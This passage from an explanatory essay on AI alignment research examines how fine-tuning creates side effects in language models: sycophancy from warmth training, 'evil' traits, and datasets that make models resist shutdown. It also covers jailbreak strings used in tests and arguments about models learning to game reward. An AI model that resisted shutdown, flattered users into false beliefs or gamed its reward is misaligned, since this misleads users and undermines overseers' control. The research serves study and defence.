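The link is clear in the misaligned Mistral model. Before fine-tuning, it was almost undetectable in one model and slightly reversed in the other, so measuring it then would have given no warning. Fine-tuning may have changed the kernel and created much of the overlap. Alternatively, the method may have missed a weak link that was there from the start, since it used only the last four blocks of each network and compressed the gradients heavily.

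The distance that Li and colleagues measured did work in advance, but for a different task. It predicts which prompts will draw the worst replies after harmful training data has affected the model, whereas Reddy and colleagues were trying to tell harmful data from harmless data. Even predicting the worst prompts is only partly solved. Li and colleagues averaged their scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer that gave the best correlation. When Zhang and colleagues predicted the scores of individual questions from activations recorded before fine-tuning, they explained 20% to 50% of the variation.

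Gradients did better at finding data that weakens safety in general. Reddy and colleagues took Tulu 3, a public collection of 939,343 fine-tuning examples, and removed the 20% whose gradients overlapped most with those of unsafe replies. They then trained three small models on the rest and attacked them with strings of characters designed to make them comply with harmful requests. Compared with training on the full collection, the attacks' success rate fell from 47.7% to 37% for Qwen, from 38% to 30% for Llama and from 48% to 41% for Olmo. Removing the 20% that a language model judged least safe made almost no difference.

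This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because Reddy and colleagues changed the data and the behaviour changed as predicted. They computed all the gradients on a single small Qwen model that had not gone through the fine-tuning, so some overlaps carry over between models. But when they removed 40% of the data, the attack succeeded against Llama 39% of the time, slightly more often than with no filtering.

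### Changing the gradient along a trait

Developers who know which trait they want to avoid can try to block it during training. *Preventative steering* adds the direction for the trait to the model's activations, and *inoculation prompting* adds an instruction to show the trait, such as "be evil", to the prompt. Both additions push the model towards the trait, yet when developers remove them after training, the model shows less of it than if it had been trained without them.

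As a simple example, suppose an activation *h* measures how evil the model's reply is, and the model predicts the training text best when *h* is 1, with a loss of ½(*h* − 1)². If *h* starts at 0, gradient descent pushes it up at a rate of 1. If engineers add 2 to the activation, *h* becomes 2 and gradient descent pushes it down at a rate of 1. If a prompt instead raises *h* to exactly 1, the gradient is zero and the parameters don't change.

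*Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) measured this push in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as it began training on cruel, manipulative replies. The researchers computed the cosine between the direction in which gradient descent would move the activations and the direction for "evil". A positive value means that training strengthens the trait. They also measured the loss and had a judge score the finished model for evil from 0 to 100.

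| Method | Push along "evil" | Loss on the training text | Evil score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.0122 | 3.703 | 91.7 |
| Preventative steering | −0.0214 | 3.968 | 33.3 |
| Inoculation prompting | 0.0023 | 3.358 | 31.6 |

As in the simple example, steering reversed the push and inoculation reduced it nearly to zero. Steering can also remove a trait that a model already has. Grant and colleagues continued training a model that was very evil to begin with. Steering left it 61 points less evil than training without a defence did, while inoculation made a difference of less than one point. A single fixed prompt worked better than the three they normally alternated between, but it still removed much less of the trait than steering did.

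The push also predicted how a defence against one trait would affect another. Before any training, Grant and colleagues calculated that adding the "evil" direction would reverse the push along both evil and sycophancy, whereas adding the sycophancy direction would reverse only the push along sycophancy. The fine-tuned models matched these predictions. In training on sycophantic data, adding the "evil" direction lowered the sycophancy score from 94.1 to 59.2. In training on evil data, the evil score was still 81.4 with the sycophancy direction at a high strength, but fell to 44.5 with the "evil" direction at a much lower strength.

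The trait-by-trait kernel could not show such an asymmetry, since under plain gradient descent the coupling of evil to sycophancy equals the coupling of sycophancy to evil. Grant and colleagues instead measured how adding one direction to the activations changes the slope of the loss along another. That slope depends on the training text as well as the network, so there is no reason for the effect to be symmetric.

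They then tested whether the push causes the trait by changing the push directly during training, and found that its direction can control the trait. When they forced the push to be negative throughout one pass over the evil data, the model's evil score was 0.5, compared with 90.0 normally. When they forced it to be positive on harmless data, the score was 97.7, though the model's replies also became much less coherent.

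But when they removed the push, the score was 89.6, almost the same as with no intervention. The model must be able to learn the trait through other directions. Removing the push also weakened the protection that steering provided, raising the evil score from 23.6 to 43.2, but had no effect on the protection that inoculation provided. The inoculation prompt therefore can't protect the model only by making the push vanish.

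An inoculation prompt may instead work by "explaining away" the evil in the training text. The prompt makes the text easier to predict, which reduces the loss and leaves less to learn. This fits the persona account, in which an evil reply is weak evidence about the Assistant's own character if the Assistant was told to be evil. It doesn't fit steering, which protected the model even at strengths that raised the loss. The size of the push is also a poor predictor of how well a defence will work. In the same Qwen model, steering strongly shifted the push along hallucination but lowered the hallucination score only from 99.3 to 86.0. On Llama-3.1-8B, inoculation shifted the push along evil less than steering did but protected far better, with an evil score of 0.9 compared with 55.8 for steering.

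### Forecasting side effects before training

Someone has to suspect a trait before they can block it. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast side effects without any training. They ran the original model on the training data, averaged its activations, and added a multiple of that average to the model's activations while it answered test questions. The data looked harmless, but training on it tended to create a preference, such as a liking for pandas. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each favourite.

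| Favourite | Original model | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecasts for pandas and the UK are close. The one for Reagan gets the direction right but misses most of the change, and the one for New York is badly wrong. Wang and colleagues also tried a range of multiples and reported the best result for each case, which someone making a real forecast could not do. The method takes about a fifth of the computing time of fine-tuning, but on these results it isn't reliable enough to replace testing the trained model.

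People find the task difficult too. Ye and colleagues built 6,575 datasets that look fairly ordinary but cause at least one of eight side effects, such as encouraging drunk driving or resisting shutdown. One dataset consists of everyday questions and answers, but a model trained on it responds to criticism with repetitive apologies. Ye and colleagues showed samples from the datasets to machine learning researchers, who picked a side effect from the list of eight. In 63% of trials, the researchers picked one that the dataset caused. Guessing would have scored 50%, because most datasets caused several. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, scored 86%.

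That comparison makes the model look somewhat better than it was. When it did not name the side effect that Ye and colleagues had intended, it usually answered that the trained model would resist shutdown, which was true for 67% of the datasets. Giving that answer every time would have beaten the researchers. When only the intended side effect counts as correct, the model still did much better than the researchers, with 57% right against their 21%, where guessing would get 12.5%.

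The datasets also show how much a side effect depends on the data rather than on the particular network. Ye and colleagues designed them using a small Qwen model, then trained five other Qwen and Llama models on them. In 72% of cases, the side effect appeared in all five. This fell to 53% among the datasets whose side effects AI judges had found hardest to guess. For some datasets, the side effect did not reappear even when the researchers repeated the training, so predictions may have to be probabilities.

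## What does it explain to say that training selected a behaviour?

Correctly predicting a side effect does not explain why it happened. People often say that training selected the behaviour, but they use this phrase for several different causes, which call for different remedies. A study of chatbots trained to be warmer is a good test case because it included several extra experiments to narrow down the cause.

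### Warmer models that made more mistakes

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT. They told GPT-4o to rewrite the 3,667 replies in a warmer style without changing the meaning or the facts. They then fine-tuned two Llama models, a Mistral model, a Qwen model and GPT-4o on the new replies.

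They measured warmth by using a small language model to compare a text's probability after phrases such as "My friend said" with its probability after phrases such as "The stranger said". Warmth rose sharply during the first two passes through the data and then levelled off, so they compared each original model with its version after two passes.

Both versions answered questions from four tests on trivia, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the test. Training for warmth raised the error rate by 7.43 percentage points on average, with the largest increase in medicine (8.6 points) and the smallest in trivia (4.9). The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and shrank to 5.24 when the user expressed admiration or deference towards the model.

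To measure sycophancy, the researchers added a false belief to each question, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." The warm models' error rate was then 11 points higher than the originals'. The gap was already about 7 points without the false belief, so only about 4 of the 11 points reflect extra agreement with the user.

### Five possible causes

The training objective rewarded the models for predicting warm replies, and nobody intended it to reward agreement with false beliefs. Someone who says training selected the extra sycophancy could still mean any of the following.

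| Possible cause | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy itself improved the score | Change only the sycophancy in a reply and score it again |
| Warmth improved the score and raised sycophancy through a coupling | Retrain on the same conversations without the warmth |
| Sycophancy drifted upwards by chance, with no effect on the score | Repeat the training with new random seeds and new samples of data |
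| Sycophancy was left over from earlier training | Compare saved versions of the model from before and during training |
| The optimiser favoured sycophancy | Keep the data and objective the same and change the optimiser |

Several of these can be true at once. But only if sycophancy itself improved the score was there selection *for* sycophancy in Sober's sense.

### By-products and their critics

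Biologists have long disagreed about how readily to assume that a trait spread because of its own benefits. Gould and Lewontin (1979), in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, criticised what they called the adaptationist programme, which splits an organism into separate traits and proposes a benefit for each. They also argued that a trait's present use need not explain its origin. Male tyrannosaurs may have used their small front legs in courtship, but this would not explain why the legs became so small.

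The spandrels in Gould and Lewontin's title are the tapering triangular spaces between the arches that support the dome of St Mark's in Venice. Putting a round dome on arches unavoidably leaves such spaces, although the mosaics in them fit so well that a visitor might think the architect designed the spaces to hold them. Gould (1997), in *The exaptive excellence of spandrels as a term and prototype*, defined spandrels as forms that are necessary by-products of another design decision.

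The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought Gould and Lewontin had picked a bad example. His *One Fan's Pratfalls* (1996) points out that the surfaces in St Mark's, which architects call pendentives, help to carry the dome and also reflect choices about its appearance. The mosaics therefore make use of an earlier adaptation, which is consistent with adaptationism. Dennett later added that the idea of a spandrel presupposes adaptations, since a by-product must be a by-product of something.

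Dennett's objection to the building example is convincing, but it does not show that by-products are rare in organisms. His later point is more useful here because it applies to any claim that a behaviour is a by-product. To call sycophancy a by-product of warmth, we need evidence that training favoured warmth and that the two are linked, even if we can't think of any benefit to sycophancy.

### What the warmth experiments rule out

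Direct selection is unlikely to explain much of the effect, though the rewritten replies may have introduced a little. The rewriting instructions, which appear in an earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), told GPT-4o to preserve all factual details but also to acknowledge and validate the user's feelings. A rewrite meant to validate a feeling could easily validate a claim as well. The researchers compared a random sample of 50 rewritten messages with the originals. If 2% of the replies (about 73) had gained an endorsement of something false, a sample of that size would miss all of them 36% of the time. Counting such endorsements in the full set and retraining without them would show how much they contributed to the effect.

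The best evidence for a coupling comes from a control experiment. Ibrahim and colleagues rewrote the same replies in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral) and trained three of the models on them. The changes in error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, depending on the model and the type of question. So fine-tuning on these conversations does not by itself make models less accurate. The researchers acknowledge that the warm and cold replies may differ in more than warmth.

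Three original models also tended to become less accurate when given the warmth instructions in a prompt, without any training, though the drop was smaller and less consistent than after fine-tuning. So at least part of the link between warmth and error must have existed before the fine-tuning.

Error rates rose in all five models, so chance is a poor explanation. If each rate had been equally likely to rise or fall, all five would have risen only one time in 32. But the models were all trained on the same replies, so a quirk of those replies could have affected them all. Repeating the experiment with other conversations would test for this.

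The warm models inherited some of their sycophancy from the original models, which also made more mistakes when the user stated a false belief. The increase needs another explanation, and the versions that the researchers saved during training could help to find it. If the cause is a coupling to warmth, sycophancy should level off after about two passes, as warmth did. If it kept rising through the remaining eight passes, something else must have been increasing it.

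The researchers trained the warm and cold versions of the open models with identical optimiser settings, so a bias in the optimiser alone should have made the cold models less accurate too. The effect also appeared both in the open models, which were trained with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters, and in GPT-4o, where OpenAI's service changed all the parameters. A proper test would train one model with several optimisers and compare versions that are equally warm.

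Together, these results support a coupling much better than they support the alternatives. They don't show exactly what sycophancy is coupled to, because "warmth" in this experiment included empathy, informality and validation, and the researchers did not train on each separately.

### Explaining a model by its history

If the link between warmth and sycophancy existed before the fine-tuning, a full explanation has to go further back. The computer scientist Naomi Saphra argues for this kind of explanation in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*. She says most researchers who study the insides of language models ask how a finished model works, while she asks why it works that way. The geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky wrote that nothing in biology makes sense except in the light of evolution, and Saphra says the same of AI and stochastic gradient descent, which is gradient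 descent on random batches of data.

Saphra gives the example of image classifiers, which often develop neurons that respond strongly to only one class, such as cats. When researchers stopped these neurons from forming during training, performance improved. Saphra suggests that such features may be vestigial, meaning that they developed early in training and no longer matter to how the model works.

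She also thinks that experiments on finished models can mislead. If switching off a neuron ruins a model's French, the neuron may be responsible for French, or it may just interact strongly with the rest of the network. Training history offers two further checks:

- A structure and the ability it supports should appear at about the same time. In one type of language model, an internal structure formed, and immediately afterwards the model improved rapidly at some difficult points of grammar.
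- Across many training runs with different random starts, the structure and the behaviour should vary together.

Neither check is conclusive, since some third change could produce both the structure and the ability. The image example is more persuasive because researchers intervened during training instead of only watching it. Saphra notes the practical obstacles that companies rarely share versions of a model saved partway through training and researchers can hardly ever compare several runs of a large model.

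Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two possible origins for the link they found between warmth and sycophancy. People often soften the truth to be kind, so the pretraining text may already connect warmth with agreement. Alternatively, the people who rated replies in earlier post-training may have preferred warm replies to correct ones. To test which is right, researchers could give the same warmth training to a base model, which has only been through pretraining, and to its post-trained version. If sycophancy rises equally in both, the link probably comes from pretraining.

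### When two properties always occur together

Saphra's checks rely on variation, and training data sometimes provide none. Jerry Fodor thought the same difficulty undermined the theory of natural selection. In *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010), he and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini discussed polar bears, which are white and match their surroundings. The two properties occur together wherever polar bears live, so both are correlated with having more offspring. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini concluded that the theory gives no way to tell which property selection was for.

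Critics, including the philosopher Simon Blackburn, replied that two traits can always occur together in nature even though only one of them produces the advantage. If white bears would lose their advantage in a green landscape, for example, then the advantage comes from matching their surroundings rather than from being white, even if no bear ever leaves the snow. Biologists can sometimes run such tests, as they did with peppered moths.

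Fodor accepted that scientists can discover which trait causes success, but he objected that the theory of natural selection does not identify it. Sober's toy sorts balls by size because of its holes, and Fodor argued that the general theory describes no such mechanism. The philosophers Philip Kitcher and Ned Block replied that nobody expected it to. They argued that facts about birds and tree trunks explain why dark moths survive, and that biologists need nothing more. This seems right, but it concedes to Fodor that the word "selection" does not identify the cause without such facts.

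In training, engineers usually have the scoring rule and can apply it to cases that never occurred. This shows what the score depends on, but not what the network has come to depend on, which may be different.

Take a video game in which an agent earns reward for reaching a coin, and the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent computes a score for moving right:

score = *v* × (direction of the coin) + *w* × (direction of the end of the level)

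Each direction is coded as 1 for right and −1 for left. Both are always 1 during training, so the score is always *v* + *w*, and the gradient has the same entry for both weights. Suppose training continues until the score is 2. The table shows what happens afterwards in a new level with the coin on the left and the end on the right.

| Starting *v* and *w* | Optimiser | Final *v* and *w* | Score in the new level | The agent goes |
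|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.2 | Plain gradient descent | 1.2 and 0.8 | −0.4 | Left, to the coin |
| 0.2 and 0.6 | Plain gradient descent | 0.8 and 1.2 | 0.4 | Right, away from the coin |
| 0.6 and 0.2 | Steps for *w* three times as large | 0.9 and 1.1 | 0.2 | Right, away from the coin |

All three agents behave identically in training. The reward depends on the coin in every case, so training selected for reaching the coin, in Sober's sense. But we can't tell from this which agent we have. That depends on the starting weights and the optimiser, so any explanation of why an agent runs past the coin should include them.

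The warmth study may contain a similar tie. If none of the training conversations included a user with a false belief, a warm, honest model and a warm, agreeable one would fit the data equally well.

### Do we need to know the mechanism?

AI researchers have argued about the same problem in predicting what advanced AIs will want. According to a common *selection argument*, reinforcement learning selects for high reward, so a capable AI will end up pursuing reward. Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, disputed this in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects as strongly for reaching red objects as for getting reward. Turner thinks we should instead ask which computations led to the reward, because training strengthens those computations.

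A critic replied beneath the essay that when one model gets a lower loss than another, this is both strong evidence that gradient descent will learn the lower-loss model and a mechanistic explanation of why. Because real rewards are imperfect, the critic argued, an AI that chooses actions for their expected reward will tend to outscore one that only tries to complete the task. The critic added that such reasoning doesn't have to be present at the start, since GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, began with random parameters and still learned to use the meanings of words. Turner answered that a lower loss explains why a result *should* happen, but not the chain of causes that produces it.

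In a later discussion, LawrenceC defended a version of the selection argument that deals with ties. In this version, as AIs train on more kinds of task, fewer accidental features will match the reward perfectly, so strategies that rely on an imperfect match will lose to strategies that aim at the reward itself. LawrenceC called this outcome quite likely but not inevitable. The researcher Steven Byrnes objected that programmers also shape the process, and would presumably redesign a training run that was heading towards an AI that games its reward.

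Turner responded with an analogy about a gunsmith who understands natural selection but knows little about animals. The gunsmith expects wolves to evolve sniper rifles because rifles would give them an enormous advantage, but no series of mutations would produce one. Similarly, suppose a game-playing AI could earn a million points through a glitch that requires 300 exact actions. Even if it chose each correct action half the time, it would find the glitch about once in 10⁹⁰ attempts, so training would never reinforce it. Turner made one exception, for traits that already vary among the candidates in a way selection can act on. We can predict that such a trait will spread even if we don't know how it works.

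Each side is right about different cases. When two behaviours both occur in training and one scores better, its lower loss is good evidence that training will favour it, and the gradient provides the mechanism. When they score the same, or one never occurs, comparing their losses is little help, and a prediction has to rest on the starting weights, the optimiser and which behaviours the model happens to produce during training.

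Broader training helps in the coin game, but slowly. If the coin is on the left in 1% of levels, where the score should be −2, only *v* = 2 and *w* = 0 fit every level, and the weights eventually reach those values. But the difference between the two weights approaches its final value 99 times more slowly than their sum does. LawrenceC's argument therefore holds in the long run, but a developer who stops training early could still get an agent that runs past the coin.

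Neither side's argument covers the warm chatbots well, because a coupled behaviour can grow without lowering the loss itself.

### The answer depends on the list of traits

A measurement of direct selection on a trait holds fixed only the other traits included in the analysis, so including another trait can change the result, and even its sign.

In the earlier example, one training step raised praise by 0.5, although direct selection on praise was −0.3 when warmth was also included among the traits. Someone who measured only praise would estimate selection on it at 0.5 and infer that the objective favours it.

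Now suppose that users also dislike wordy replies, and that praise makes replies wordier. Let wordiness have a diagonal entry of 1 in the kernel, a coupling of 0.36 with praise and none with warmth. If direct selection is 0.6 for warmth, 0.2 for praise and −0.5 for wordiness, the changes in warmth and praise are exactly the same as before:

- warmth: 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.76
- praise: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 − 0.36 × 0.5 = 0.5

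| Traits on the list | Apparent direct selection on praise |
|---|---|
| Praise | +0.5 |
| Praise and warmth | −0.3 |
| Praise, warmth and wordiness | +0.2 |

Adding wordiness to the list shows that users do like praise and object only to the extra words. In general, leaving out a trait adds *K*⁻¹*k*β₀ to the values for the listed traits, where *K* is the kernel for the listed traits, *k* is the column of their couplings to the omitted trait, and β₀ is direct selection on the omitted trait. This error is zero if the omitted trait doesn't affect the objective or isn't coupled to any listed trait.

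Editing replies doesn't remove the problem. Deleting the praise from a reply also shortens the reply, so the change in score combines both effects. To isolate the effect of praise, experimenters would have to replace the praise with neutral words of the same length, which requires them to have already thought of length.

Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether reply length confounded their result. The warm models' replies averaged 734 characters, compared with 877 for the originals, and shorter replies contained more errors. Controlling for length reduced the estimated effect of warmth training from 7.43 points to 6.99. Length therefore explains little of the effect, but the check does not test for confounding by traits that nobody measured.

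### When is a larger penalty enough?

Developers who want to reduce sycophancy need to know its cause, because a larger penalty works better for some causes than others. If sycophancy is left over from earlier training or drifted upwards, the objective doesn't favour it, and a modest penalty should be enough. If the score favours sycophancy, developers need to correct the score or make the penalty large enough to outweigh its effect. If sycophancy is coupled to a behaviour that developers want, the penalty also slows down that behaviour.

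Suppose both behaviours have diagonal entries of 1 in the kernel and the coupling between them is *c*. Warmth has a reward of 1, and praise has a penalty of *p*. A step then changes warmth by 1 − *cp* and praise by *c* − *p*. Praise falls if *p* is greater than *c*, and warmth still rises if *p* is less than 1/*c*.

| Coupling | Penalties that lower praise but still raise warmth | Growth of warmth when praise stays level, compared with no penalty |
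|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 to 2 | 75% |
| 0.8 | 0.8 to 1.25 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.99 to 1.01 | 2% |
| 1 | None | 0% |

A larger penalty is enough when the coupling is moderate and developers can accept slower progress on warmth. With a coupling near 1, the range of useful penalties almost disappears. Removing the part of each step that would raise praise is no better, because it produces the same step as a penalty equal to the coupling. Developers then have to change the coupling itself, so that the network can become warmer without using the parameters that also produce praise.

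They also need data in which one behaviour sometimes appears without the other. If every warm reply in the data contains praise, a penalty on praise penalises warmth just as much. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists. They leave open whether either approach would preserve both qualities.

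Such examples might only add pressure against sycophancy, which would offset the coupling for as long as they remain in the training data. Or they might teach the network to represent warmth and agreement separately, which would weaken the coupling. To find out which, researchers could train a model on the therapists' replies and then give it the original warmth training. If sycophancy rises as much as it did in the first study, the coupling is still there.
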